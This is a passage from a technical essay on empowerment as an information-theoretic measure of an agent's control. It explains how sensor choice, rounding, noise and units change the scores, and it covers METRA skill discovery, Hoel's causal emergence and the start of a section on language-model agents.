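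The scores fit this description. In four moves an agent can reach nine horizontal positions, so a sensor that registered only horizontal movement would score log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The best sensor for an agent 20 squares due east of the source scores 3.25 bits.

In 2008 Klyubin and colleagues repeated the search at every distance from 0 to 20 squares and found that the best layout changed abruptly. Clusters scored best up to a distance of 11 and arcs from 12 onwards, roughly where the source passes out of the detectors' range. Arcs already existed in the population at shorter distances, but they scored lower. The researchers had not given the algorithm any information about distance, direction or dimensions. They compare the change to a phase transition, such as water freezing, and suggest that a principle like empowerment might help explain why animals have such varied senses.

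The search did not always settle on one layout, however. For starting squares far from the source, repeated runs gave almost the same sensor each time. At the source and ten squares due east of it, they gave different layouts with identical scores. The counting rule predicts such ties, because any sensor that divides the 41 reachable squares into 20 groups scores log₂ 20 bits, however the squares are grouped. Maximising empowerment here determines how many groups the sensor distinguishes, but not which squares belong to each.

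### Why detectors must have a cost

A sensor that makes every distinction another sensor makes, plus some more, can never score lower than that sensor. Unless something else limits the search for the best sensor, the score therefore gives no incentive to stop adding distinctions or to remove useless ones. Salge and colleagues explain that the penalty on detectors was meant to avoid such degenerate results.

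Adding a detector in this experiment did not always make the sensor finer, because the reading shows only which detector is nearest to the source. Suppose an agent is 20 squares east of the source and has one detector five squares to its north and another five squares to its south. A step north brings the southern detector nearer to the source than the northern one, and a step south does the reverse, so the agent has at least 1 bit of control. If a third detector is added ten squares to the agent's west, it is the nearest after any four moves, so the reading never changes and the score is zero. The inequality still holds because the new sensor no longer makes the distinction that the old one made. A sensor that reported the signal strength at all three detectors would be a true refinement and could not lower the score.

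The penalty of 0.001 bits per detector was too small to limit the number of useful detectors. If each new detector adds one reading that the agent can produce at will, going from 19 readings to 20 raises the score by log₂ (20/19), or 0.074 bits, which is 74 times the penalty. Even going from 40 to 41 would add 0.036 bits. Near the source, the maximum of 20 detectors limited the score, and the penalty only removed detectors that contributed almost nothing. Klyubin and colleagues describe the penalty's exact value as arbitrary, though small. Under the same assumption about new readings, the best sensor would have had 14 detectors if the penalty had been 0.1 bits per detector.

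The best sensor resolution therefore depends on how many bits of empowerment each added detector must contribute to be worth having, and the theory of empowerment does not set that number. Biology might set it for animals. Klyubin and colleagues cite evidence that nervous systems use a good deal of energy to process information, and they describe an animal with eyes that lives in complete darkness. Its eyes add nothing to its empowerment, so if they use any energy at all, the animal does better without them. If that energy were not counted, blind and sighted animals in the dark would score equally, and there would be no pressure to keep or lose eyes. If the animal can produce a flash that its eyes detect, empowerment favours keeping both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash has no other use.

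### Sensors that register everything

If the search could choose any sensor without penalty, it could easily reach the highest possible score. The capacity of a channel cannot exceed the logarithm of its number of inputs, and a sensor that records every past action attains this limit. This is why that sensor gave every square of the maze 5 log₂ 5, or 11.61 bits.

The recording sensor would give the same score on every square in all four versions of the box world, so the fixed box would no longer lower scores and the pushable box would no longer raise them. On the empty grid, a record of the last four actions would be enough, because the starting position can be worked out from those actions and the final position. The detectors in the evolution experiments could not form such a record because they could measure only the signal from the source.

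Salge and colleagues trace this "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" to two limits on the capacity, set by the number of action sequences and the number of readings. If one of these numbers is much larger than the other, the score may reach the lower limit everywhere, and then it cannot rank anything. An agent that perceives everything reaches the limit set by its actions, while an agent that can do everything reaches the limit set by its sensor, as in the maze once every square is within reach. The same thing happened in the search for actions when Klyubin and colleagues allowed longer jumps. Four actions were then enough to give the maximum of 4 bits at all six starting squares, and the difference between near and far disappeared.

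The name refers to the gods in the story of the Trojan War, who could take a meaningful part in events only through humans with limited knowledge and power. Salge and colleagues conclude that empowerment can guide an agent only if both its senses and its actions are limited. In 2013 they called the choice of suitable limits an open research question.

The map for the unseen pushable box is also flat, but for the opposite reason. The sensor omits the box, which is the only thing that made some squares different from others. Neither the number of actions nor the number of positions limits the result, since 5.93 bits is far below the 11.61 that five actions allow and the grid is infinite. The sensors that produce a ranking lie between one that omits the box and one that records every action, and they do not all produce the same ranking.

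### Does the body settle the choice?

Klyubin and colleagues answer the objection that the sensor is arbitrary by arguing that an agent's body determines it. They define what an agent does by what it perceives, and set aside how much influence it has from a "god's eye view". In their example, a neurosurgeon notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result, directly or indirectly, this control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. According to their 2008 paper, once the agent's sensors and actuators and their resolution are given, the main remaining choice is how many steps to look ahead.

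On this view, the agent that sees the box and the agent that does not are different agents. Their maps differ because their bodies differ, much as a deaf and a hearing person have different control over what they hear, so it is a mistake to ask which map is correct. This reply works well for a simple device with a single gauge, and it rules out changing the sensor just because another description is more convenient.

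An agent's body is less helpful for choosing the sensor reading when it could supply more than one. Klyubin and colleagues allow the reading to include the agent's memory. An animal that remembers its last five movements has a complete record of them, and if that record counts as part of the reading, every place has the same empowerment. The body does not determine whether the record counts, so a researcher has to decide to leave it out.

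The group's own experiments also use only part of what an agent can perceive. In the 2008 paper, an agent pushes a cart, which has a pole hinged to its top, left or right. It chooses each push to maximise its empowerment over the next ten pushes, and this balances the pole even though the agent was not given that goal. Empowerment here measures the agent's control over the angle of the pole. Once the pole leans too far for any sequence of pushes to save it, every sequence ends with the same angle and empowerment is zero. If the position of the cart were used instead, the agent would still have control over that reading after the pole had fallen. The choice of reading therefore helps to explain why maximising empowerment balances the pole.

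Salge and colleagues openly recommended such choices in 2013, when they suggested using a location sensor to make an agent concentrate on changing its location. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) applied this idea in a three-dimensional world of blocks inspired by Minecraft. The agent has twelve actions, including walking and picking up, placing or destroying a block. To estimate its empowerment, it simulates 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions and counts the different outcomes. It knows where every block is at the start, but it counts two outcomes as the same if it ends up in the same place, however it has rearranged the blocks.

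Salge and colleagues ran agents with three different bodies for 1,000 turns each in a world of 3 by 3 by 8 blocks. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and built staircases. An agent that could not climb mostly stayed where it was, since it could not have got out of a hole. A flying agent cleared away the blocks in the middle. All three agents chose their actions by the same method, so the researchers attribute the different results to the different bodies.

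All three agents had the same location sensor, though, and the structures they built all served movement. Salge and colleagues say that this sensor focused the agents on mobility, and that one that detected neighbouring blocks might lead them to build other things. But counting every arrangement of blocks as a separate outcome could bring back the problem of the Greek gods. If most of the 1,000 simulated sequences ended in different arrangements, the empowerment estimate would be close to its maximum of log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits, wherever the agent stood.

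A sensor that registers only an agent's location can still be enough for the agent to avoid danger. In another of these experiments, lava spread through the world and killed any agent it touched. A dead agent cannot change its location, so its empowerment is zero, and agents avoided the lava without any separate penalty for dying. They built islands, dams or tunnels, and none died in about 50 trials.

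Recent work still scores only part of the state. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, 125 simulated agents move at constant speed and tend to align with their neighbours, as in a standard model of flocking. Each agent also steers to increase its own empowerment, which is calculated using only its own heading as the sensor reading. In the standard model, nearly all agents end up moving the same way, which leaves each with little control over its direction. The agents that seek empowerment instead form a band in which two streams move in opposite directions.

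An earlier flocking model by Charlesworth and Turner rewarded agents for being able to reach many different views of their neighbours, which is close to empowerment with a visual sensor. Those agents stayed together and moved in the same direction. The 2026 paper's model differs from this one in more than its sensor, so comparing them does not isolate the sensor's effect. The paper still concludes that the choice of sensor matters, and predicts that groups with different sensors will organise themselves differently.

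## Continuous positions: rounding, rescaling and noise

Most of the worlds so far consisted of separate squares or readings. A robot's position, speed and joint angles vary continuously, so a researcher must decide which values to treat as different before counting outcomes. The obvious method is to round them. Salge and colleagues describe a case in which rounding gives some places higher empowerment than others even though all the places are alike.

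An agent on a uniform line can stay where it is or move 0.2 to either side. It can reach three positions from any point, so with an exact position sensor its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, everywhere. If the sensor rounds positions to whole numbers, empowerment depends on where the agent stands. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, which all round to 1, so its empowerment is 0 bits. From 1.5 it can reach 1.3, 1.5 and 1.7, which round to 1, 2 and 2, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

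Both scores are below 1.585 bits, as the theorem on merging requires. But an agent that seeks higher empowerment would now walk towards the points halfway between whole numbers, although they have no advantage over other points. On the uniform line, merging creates a difference between equivalent states, whereas in the earlier examples it erased or reversed existing differences.

The preferred places also depend on where the bin boundaries lie. If the sensor rounds down instead of to the nearest whole number, the agent scores 1 bit at 1.0 and 0 bits at 1.5. The bins are still the same width, but the ranking of the two points is reversed.

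Salge and colleagues call the difference a pure artefact of the binning unless the agent's real sensor changes its reading at those boundaries, as a detector of floor tiles would. In that case, an agent near an edge does have more control over what it perceives.

With bins narrower than 0.2, the three positions always fall into different bins and the artefact disappears. But if the bins are so fine that every action sequence ends in its own bin, all states have the same maximum score, as they did for an agent that recorded all its actions. If the channel comes from recorded data, fine bins also contain few observations each, and chance differences between them can look like control. Researchers can vary the bin widths so that each bin holds about the same number of observations, but Salge and colleagues warn that they must then use the same bins for every state they compare.

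### Why a continuous channel needs noise and a limit

Leaving the values unrounded does not solve the problem, because a continuous channel without noise has infinite capacity. Suppose an action can be any number between 0 and 1 and the reading reproduces it exactly. With three decimal places the agent can produce 1,000 different readings, and with thirty, 10³⁰. Because the number of decimal places is unlimited, so is the number of bits. An agent that can move up to a millimetre therefore has the same infinite empowerment as one that can move up to a kilometre.

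A simulation with a finite list of actions gives a finite score, but that score can be equally uninformative. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2011) point out that in a deterministic continuous world each action usually leads to a different state, so every starting state gets the maximum score. They therefore add a little Gaussian noise (random error that follows a bell curve) and interpret it as the limited resolution of the agent's actions or sensors. A physical robot already has such noise, but in a deterministic simulation all of it comes from the researcher.

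Even with noise, the capacity is unbounded if actions can be arbitrarily strong, because the agent could space its outcomes so far apart that noise would rarely make one look like another. The usual remedy is a limit P on the average squared action, which engineers call a power limit.

With both in place, the capacity has a simple formula. Let the reading be S = A + Z, where A is the action and Z is Gaussian noise with variance N that does not depend on the action. Write h for differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous quantities. Then

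I(A; S) = h(S) − h(Z).

The power limit keeps the variance of S at or below P + N. Of all distributions with a given variance v, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, ½ log₂(2πev). The agent can make S Gaussian by choosing A from a Gaussian distribution with variance P, so

C = ½ log₂ 2πe(P + N) − ½ log₂ 2πeN = ½ log₂(1 + P/N).

If the permitted power P and the noise variance N are both 1, the capacity is 0.5 bits. It grows without limit as N approaches zero or as P increases.

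### Where a change of units changes the score

P and N are numbers in particular units, and this is where renaming can go wrong. The table starts from P = N = 1 and shows the effect of four changes:

| Change | Variance due to actions | Variance due to noise | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| Action units ten times smaller, limit still 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.007 |
| Action units ten times smaller, limit converted to 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
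| Reading multiplied by 10 after the noise | 100 | 100 | 0.500 |
| Quantity multiplied by 10 before the noise | 100 | 1 | 3.329 |

If actions are measured in units ten times smaller, the number for each action is ten times larger. A numerical limit of 1 then allows only actions a tenth as strong as before, so empowerment drops from 0.5 bits to 0.007 bits even though the agent's motor is the same. Converting the limit to the new units restores the original value. The drop is consistent with the renaming theorem, which applies only if the limit is converted too.

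Multiplying a sensor reading by 10 after the noise has been added leaves empowerment unchanged, because it enlarges the effect of the actions and the noise equally. The same is true of any other one-to-one change to the noisy reading, such as cubing it. Multiplying the quantity before the noise is added increases empowerment, because the action becomes easier to detect. If an engineer installs an amplifier there, the agent gains real control over its reading. In a simulation, the same increase can happen by accident if a programmer converts positions from metres to centimetres but still adds noise with a variance of 1, which makes the simulated sensor a hundred times more precise.

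A forgotten conversion can also reverse a ranking. Suppose an agent has two levers and two gauges, each gauge has noise with a variance of 1 square foot, and the power limit applies to the two levers' movements together. In state X, one lever moves its gauge by twice its own movement and the other does nothing. In state Y, each lever moves its own gauge by √2 times its movement. The capacities are

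C_X = ½ log₂(1 + 4P) and C_Y = log₂(1 + P).

With a limit of 1 square foot, X scores 1.16 bits and Y scores 1. If someone measures the lever movements in yards instead of feet but leaves the limit at 1, the real limit becomes 9 square feet. X then scores 2.60 bits and Y scores 3.32.

Salge and colleagues found such a reversal when they increased the power limit in a simulation of a pendulum with a motor. At each step the agent chose the acceleration that led to the highest expected empowerment, and the pendulum typically swung up and balanced upright. At higher power levels, a new region of high empowerment appeared around the lowest position, and the pendulum stayed there. As with the levers, an agent with little power does best to put it all into its most effective means of control, but this brings diminishing returns, so an agent with more power gains more where it has several means.

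If P describes the real motor, the reversal is a fact about the agent, since an agent with a strong motor can reach other positions from the bottom without clever manoeuvres. But Salge and colleagues limited the average square of the action because this makes the capacity easy to compute, and they expect other limits to suit real robots better.

The formulas for X and Y depend only on the ratio of power to noise, so reducing the noise variance to a ninth has the same effect as raising the power limit from 1 to 9. When researchers add noise to a deterministic simulation, the amount they choose can therefore determine which state scores higher.

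### Formulas that leave the noise out

Some recent methods omit the noise term from the final score. In one dimension, *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) scores a state by half the natural logarithm of the final variance, which is P + N in the simple channel, without subtracting the corresponding term for the noise. If the noise is the same in every state, omitting that term does not change how the states rank. But the score then depends on the units of the final state, and using units ten times smaller adds the equivalent of 3.3 bits.

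*C-STEP* (Daubt and Redder, 2026) replaces the capacity with the differential entropy of the next state. The largest value the agent can achieve is the logarithm of the volume of the region it can reach. The paper justifies the change by showing that small noise that is the same in all states lowers every capacity by the same constant, so the states with the largest reachable volume also have the highest capacity.

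The argument works for a given set of coordinates, but volume depends on which coordinates are used. Suppose a cart with a mass of 2 kilograms can reach any speed from 0 to 2 metres per second in state U, and any speed from 3 to 4 in state V. U's range of speeds is twice as wide as V's. The cart's kinetic energy in joules is the square of its speed, so its energy can be anything from 0 to 4 in U and from 9 to 16 in V, which gives V the wider range. Each speed corresponds to exactly one energy, so switching from speed to energy only renames the outcomes. The ranking changes because noise that is equally strong at all speeds when measured in speed is stronger at high speeds when measured in energy.

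Units also matter when the score becomes part of a reward. Daubt and Redder trained a simulated drone to fly to a target past an obstacle. They multiplied the reward for approaching the target by log(c × volume), where the volume covers only collision-free paths and c sets the degree of caution. On 100 test maps, the drone succeeded 82 per cent of the time with the plain reward, 89 per cent with c = 10, 92 per cent with c = 1 and 99 per cent with c = 0.5. Measuring volume in cubic centimetres instead of cubic metres has the same effect as multiplying c by a million, so a value of c can be interpreted only if the unit is given.

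### Papers that state their conventions

Two papers from 2026 make these choices explicit. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* gives each agent a sensor matrix C, a noise covariance and a power budget P. C multiplies the state before the noise is added, so the capacity depends on C's units. In the paper's experiments, the sensor selects an angle. If the effect of the actions and the noise each have a variance of 1 when the angle is in radians, the capacity is 0.5 bits. If C converts the angle to degrees and the noise variance stays at 1, the capacity rises to 5.84 bits.

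Some of the noise in that paper comes from the environment, because each agent treats the other agents' actions as interference. In one experiment, an elastic tendon connected the tips of two motor-driven pendulums, and each agent tried to increase its control over its own angle. When one motor was much stronger, its agent tended to reach the upright position and hold the other back. With motors of similar strength, both agents could reach it together. A strong neighbour reduces an agent's control whatever the units, whereas the fixed observation noise is included to represent an imperfect sensor and keep the capacity finite.

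Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose a standard for comparing how efficiently machines turn energy into control. They define empowerment at a stated resolution ε, which can be the width of the bins or the scale of a noise model. Under their standard, researchers must report ε and use the same ε for every system they compare. They describe the resulting numbers as relative to a benchmark, not universal.

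The two versions of ε behave differently on the uniform line. With bins of width 1, the rounding artefact returns, because stating the width doesn't fix where the boundaries lie. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the agent scores about 0.03 bits at every point, so there is no false preference. The score is low because steps of 0.2 are small compared with the noise.

Takahashi and Hayashi limit actions by their expected energy use in joules. This avoids the problem of the forgotten conversion, because an action uses the same energy whatever units describe it. Researchers must still decide which energy to count. If a robot uses 9 joules while idle and 1 more to achieve 0.5 bits of control, it gets 0.5 bits per joule of extra energy, but only 0.05 per joule in total. Takahashi and Hayashi recommend reporting both the idle and the extra energy, along with the time horizon, the estimation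 method and a curve showing the empowerment available at each energy limit.

### A millimetre or a kilometre apart

Even with fixed conventions, empowerment ignores the distance between outcomes once the sensor can reliably distinguish them. Suppose one person can set a room to any of 1,024 temperatures between 20.0 and 20.1 degrees, and another can only turn the heating on or off in winter. With a precise enough thermometer, the first person has 10 bits of empowerment and the second has 1.

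Because one-to-one maps leave empowerment unchanged, it cannot depend on distance: such a map can stretch a line until points a millimetre apart are a kilometre apart. Salge and colleagues note that noise restores some sensitivity to distance, because it makes close outcomes hard to distinguish. If an agent can produce two readings whose averages are two standard deviations of the noise apart, its empowerment is 0.49 bits. At ten standard deviations it is practically 1 bit, and increasing the separation to a thousand adds practically nothing.

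Ji and colleagues prove that for any ball in a continuous space, however small, and any number of skills, there is a world in which that many distinguishable skills all lead to states inside the ball. Empowerment can therefore be arbitrarily high. But if rewards change only gradually with position, choosing between these skills is of little use because they all earn almost the same reward. If the reward changes by at most 1 point per metre, outcomes within a millimetre of each other differ by at most 0.001 points, while outcomes a kilometre apart may differ by 1,000.

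Ji and colleagues prove a more favourable result for worlds with finitely many states. They give each state an independent random reward from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance equal to the number of states. An agent that learns the rewards and picks its best skill then gains, on average, at least about 0.34 points for each bit of information between skills and later states. The distance between states does not matter because neighbouring states are no more likely to have similar rewards than distant ones. The result is only a lower bound, and they give an example in which a state with less empowerment allows a larger average gain. The bound fails if the rewards vary mainly in ways the agent cannot control.

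### Rewarding distance

Researchers who train robots without a task have met the same problem. They often train the robot to learn a set of skills by maximising the mutual information between the skill and the states the robot visits, a form of effective empowerment. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) argue in *METRA* that such robots often learn simple, static behaviours because mutual information is unaffected by scale. Once an observer can tell two poses apart, making them more different does not increase the mutual information.

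METRA replaces mutual information with a Wasserstein measure, which is based on how far one would have to move probability to make the state independent of the skill. To maximise it, the method learns a map φ that turns each state into a point in a small space. Each skill has a direction z in that space, and a step from state s to state s′ earns the reward

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

The method also requires φ to map states one time step apart to points at most 1 unit apart. This prevents φ from increasing the reward just by enlarging the space, so the robot has to travel a long way to earn a large reward.

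The measure needs a definition of distance, and the usual straight-line distance depends on how one describes the state. Park and colleagues' METRA objective instead uses temporal distance, the smallest number of time steps in which the robot can get from one state to another. This distance depends only on how the world works, so renaming the states or changing their units leaves it unchanged.

However, some merges change temporal distances. If a sensor merges two squares on opposite sides of a wall in the maze, the map appears to have a passage through the wall and some distances shrink. A camera can also merge states, so Park and colleagues coloured the floor in their walking experiments to make the robot's position identifiable from the image.

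The METRA paper compared its method with 11 earlier ones on five simulated robots. Only METRA learned to move around in varied ways with the four-legged and humanoid robots that saw only camera images. An earlier method that rewarded straight-line distance worked when it received the robots' positions and joint angles directly, but it failed with images, where the distance between two sets of pixels is a poor guide to the distance between two places.

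Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, dispute the explanation. They show that METRA's way of learning φ is approximately the same as maximising a lower bound on mutual information, and that METRA's reward equals such a bound with one term removed. They also found that METRA enforces its distance limit only on average. In a trained four-legged robot, steps in the learned space had a mean squared length of 0.99, but individual steps varied widely.

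Zheng and colleagues used this analysis to build a simpler method, which performed about as well as METRA on most of six tasks. When they put the missing term back, so that the robot maximised only mutual information, it failed to discover skills. Their results weaken the case that distance explains METRA's success, but they do not show that mutual information alone is enough. Both papers test learned skills, so a failure may come from the training method and is only indirect evidence about channel capacity.

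Later work treats the distance as a choice. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) notes that other distances can replace temporal distance in the same objective, each giving a different method. *Periodic Skill Discovery* (2025) keeps temporal distance, for the same reason as Park and colleagues, and combines METRA with a method that varies how long a repeated movement takes.

METRA handles repeated movements poorly. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) confirms that skills can maximize mutual information while hardly differing from one another, and then tries METRA's objective as an alternative. Under this objective, the rewards for successive steps add up to the distance between the start and the end in the learned space, measured along the skill's direction. A robot that marches on the spot or waves an arm ends where it began, so its total reward is zero.

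## Causal emergence: a case where coarse-graining seems to add information

Merging readings or actions cannot raise a channel's capacity. Since 2013, however, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues have argued that a coarser description of a system can carry more causal information than the most detailed one. They call this causal emergence. Their measure is closely related to empowerment, so their claim seems to contradict the theorem on merging.

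The idea has some intuitive appeal. In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), Hoel asks what caused a thermostat to read 20 degrees. The temperature of the room is a better answer than the exact state of every particle in it, because many other arrangements of the particles would have produced the same reading.

### Effective information

Hoel treats a system as a channel from its state at one moment, the cause, to its state at the next, the effect. Effective information is the mutual information between the two when an experimenter sets the system to each of its n states equally often:

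EI = I(C; E), with p(c) = 1/n for every state c.

Hoel (2017), in *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory*, compares giving every intervention equal weight to running a randomised trial. Like capacity, effective information does not depend on how often each input normally occurs, but capacity uses the best weights instead of equal ones. Effective information therefore never exceeds capacity, and equals it only when equal weights are optimal.

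Hoel's simplest example has eight states. From any of the first seven, the system jumps at random to one of those seven, each with probability 1/7. The eighth state always stays as it is. If all eight starting states are equally likely, so are all eight next states, which gives H(E) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Someone who knows the starting state is still unsure between seven next states in seven cases out of eight, and is certain in the remaining case. Hence

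EI = 3 − (7/8) log₂ 7 = 0.544 bits.

We can group the first seven states into one, A, and call the eighth B. Each always leads to itself. With A and B equally likely, effective information is 1 bit, almost twice as much as before, even though the new description contains less detail.

The increase can be far larger. If 999 states jump among themselves and one stays put, effective information is 0.011 bits before grouping and still 1 bit afterwards.

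The capacity is 1 bit with or without grouping. The first seven rows of the detailed table are identical, so the information depends only on how often the system starts in the eighth state. Starting there half the time gives 1 bit in both cases.

### Where the extra bits come from

Going from eight states to two groups the effects, groups the causes and resets the weights. Making these changes one at a time shows which of them raises the score.

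| Description | Starts in the first seven states | Starts in the eighth | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight causes, eight effects | 7/8 | 1/8 | 0.544 |
| Effects grouped | 7/8 | 1/8 | 0.544 |
| Causes grouped too, old weights kept | 7/8 | 1/8 | 0.544 |
| Both grouped, weights reset to equal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Eight causes and effects again, new weights kept | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Grouping the effects only merges readings, so it cannot add information. Grouping the causes cannot add information either, as long as the group keeps the combined weight of its members. The whole gain comes from resetting the weights, which lowers the weight of each of the first seven states from 1/8 to 1/14 and raises that of the eighth from 1/8 to 1/2. The detailed description also yields 1 bit with these weights, as the last row of the table shows.

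The data-processing inequality compares a signal with a processed version of the same signal. It does not apply when comparing effective information at two scales, because the two values come from experiments with different inputs. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) points out that one can also group only the causes and leave the effects in full detail. In the eight-state example, grouping the causes already gives 1 bit.

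Capacity allows for every possible set of weights from the start, including those that grouping would introduce. For any grouping,

EI after grouping ≤ capacity after grouping ≤ capacity before grouping.

Effective information can therefore gain at most the difference between the original capacity and the original effective information. Here that difference is 0.456 bits, and grouping raises effective information by the full amount. Hoel also concludes that causal emergence is impossible in a symmetric channel, because equal weights are already optimal.

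Effective information can even rise while capacity falls. In a variant of Hoel's example, the first seven states still jump only among themselves, but each has its own transition probabilities. Grouping them raises effective information from 0.81 bits to 1 bit. The detailed channel has a capacity of at least 1.15 bits, because the next state carries some information about which of the seven preceded it. Grouping removes this information, and capacity drops to 1 bit.

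### Capacity as a ceiling

Hoel defines a system's "causal capacity" as the highest effective information that any permitted description achieves, and notes that channel capacity is an upper limit on it. Each description in effect assigns weights to the detailed states, so permitting more kinds of description can bring the best one closer to that limit.

Another of his examples has six states that jump to any of the eight at random and two that stay put:

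| Description | Weight on the six random states together | Weight on each of the other two | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight states | 75% | 12.5% | 0.63 |
| Random states left out | 0% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Random states grouped into one | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.21 |
| Best possible weights | 21.1% | 39.5% | 1.25 |

Hoel uses the second description to show that leaving states out of a model can raise effective information. Grouping the random states raises it further, but it stays slightly below the capacity of 1.25 bits because equal weights on three groups are not quite optimal. Hoel also found that, in a larger network of logic gates, allowing more kinds of simplification brought the best effective information closer to the channel capacity, which he estimated by a computer search over input distributions.

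### Is the comparison fair?

In 2017 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, called the effect a "normalization issue". Equal weights on detailed states produce unequal weights on groups, since some groups have more members. Aaronson argued that a fair comparison requires deriving the group weights from the weights on the detailed states. The detailed description then always carries at least as much information as the grouped one, because anyone who knows the detailed state can work out the group.

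Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that this rule would make the strength of a light switch depend on how many arrangements of atoms count as "up" and "down". In the eight-state example, if "up" had seven arrangements and "down" had one, a switch that worked perfectly would score 0.544 bits. Hoel also accepted that causal emergence depends on using different weights at different scales.

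Aaronson is right that the extra information comes from the weights, and Hoel is right that weighting a switch's positions by their number of atomic arrangements gives a poor measure of the switch. Capacity avoids both problems. It is 1 bit for a perfect switch at either scale, however many arrangements each position has, and grouping the arrangements never raises it. But this also means that capacity cannot favour a coarser scale over the detailed one, as Hoel wants a measure to be able to do.

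Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that the equal weights come from outside the system and that interventions on groups can be ambiguous. In the variant with seven different sets of probabilities, the effect of "put the system in A" depends on which of the seven states the experimenter picks. Hoel's method resolves the ambiguity by averaging over them equally.

Their other objection matters for empowerment over several steps. Grouping states and then running the coarse model for two steps can give a different result from running the detailed system for two steps and then grouping. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to state 3, and state 3 stays put. After two steps the system is always in state 3, so the starting state has no influence and the capacity is 0 bits. If we group states 1 and 2 with equal weights, the coarse model has a probability of 1/2 of staying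 in the group for one step and 1/4 for two, so its two-step capacity is 0.14 bits.

This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns merging the readings of a finished channel. Running the coarse model twice creates a new channel, because the model does not record which member of the group the system reached in the first step. To keep the guarantee for n-step empowerment, a researcher has to simulate all n steps in detail and merge only the final readings.

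### Other measures and the revised theory

Hoel conceded in the primer that nobody had proved that effective information is the only correct measure of causation. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) therefore tested about a dozen measures from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. Their model system had 16 states in two groups of eight and alternated between the groups. They weighted the causes in three ways: equally, by how often the system visits each state in the long run, and by closeness to the current state.

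Every measure showed causal emergence in some cases, but overall effective information never did when calculated with long-run weights. The data-processing inequality explains this, because a group's long-run frequency is the sum of its members' frequencies, as Aaronson's rule requires. Contributions from individual transitions sometimes rose, but the inequality limits only their average. Many of the other measures compare probabilities instead of counting bits, so the inequality does not limit them. In the revised version of the study, *Consilience in Causation* (2025), effective information remains the most conservative of the measures tested.

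*Causal Emergence 2.0* acknowledges that the original theory needed equal weights to detect emergence. Hoel now starts from two quantities. Determinism is high when each cause has a predictable effect, and specificity is high when different causes have different effects. Both range from 0 to 1, and adding them and subtracting 1 gives a score that equals

I(C; E) / log₂ n.

With equal weights, this is effective information divided by its maximum for n states. In the eight-state example, the score rises from 0.18 to 1. If the groups instead keep their old weights of 7/8 and 1/8, the information is 0.544 bits at both scales, but the score still rises from 0.18 to 0.54 because the divisor falls from 3 to 1. This helps explain why Hoel still finds emergence when the weights at the two scales match.

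Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, extend the revised theory to every possible grouping of a system's states, of which there are 4,140 for eight states. They still recommend equal weights at each scale, but say that earlier mathematical criticisms no longer apply. The new score does detect emergence without equal weights, but it is a ratio, and a higher ratio need not mean more information. In their six-state example, grouping the states into three suitable pairs raises the score from 0.63 to 0.84. Multiplying these scores by log₂ 6 and log₂ 3 respectively converts them back into bits, and the information falls from 1.63 bits to 1.33. A different division into three groups scores only 0.13, so the result depends heavily on which states are grouped together.

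Other researchers have kept effective information but restricted which groupings are allowed. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes versions in which the groups must also predict the detailed states to a set accuracy. This excludes some misleading groupings, but effective information can still rise because the weights change.

### Empowerment with fixed action probabilities

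Finding the best action probabilities takes extra computation, so a programmer might give every action the same probability and use the resulting mutual information as a proxy for empowerment. This proxy is effective information with actions as causes and sensor readings as effects, so it has the same weakness.

At a dead end in the maze, one-step empowerment is 1 bit. Four of the agent's five actions leave it where it is, so the proxy, which weights the actions equally, gives 0.72 bits. If the programmer replaces those four actions with a single "stay" action, the proxy rises to 1 bit, although the agent has gained no control. If the programmer adds duplicates until 99 of 100 actions leave the agent in place, the proxy falls to 0.08 bits. Someone who used the proxy to compare two robots could therefore conclude that one has more power when it only has a shorter list of commands.

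Merging sensor readings, in contrast, cannot raise the proxy, because the data-processing inequality holds for any fixed action probabilities.

Dividing the information by the logarithm of the number of readings, as the revised theory does with states, removes even that guarantee. In the channel with blanks, pressing the two buttons equally often gives 0.8 bits over three possible readings, or 0.50 of the maximum. Merging R with the blank reduces the information to 0.61 bits, but the maximum for two readings is 1 bit, so the ratio rises to 0.61.

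## Language-model agents: one state described in many wordings

One way to avoid searching for the best action probabilities is to give every action equal weight. Another is to use the agent's actual action probabilities, which gives effective empowerment. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a description of its situation, writes an action and then reads a description of the result. Effective empowerment is the practical choice for such an agent because researchers can record what it does but cannot try everything it might write.

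*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) introduced EELMA, a method that estimates effective empowerment from such records. The goal is to measure an agent's general ability without designing tasks and goals by hand. Text makes this harder because a program that compares strings counts "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two states, although they describe the same one.

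Song and colleagues therefore define the score over the hidden states of the environment, not over the text:

E(π) = the average of I(A; S* | S = s) over the states s that the agent visits under its policy π.

Here A is the agent's next action and S* is the state a random number of steps later. That number is k with probability (1 − γ)γ^k, so earlier states get more weight than later ones. With γ = 0.9, the average is nine steps.

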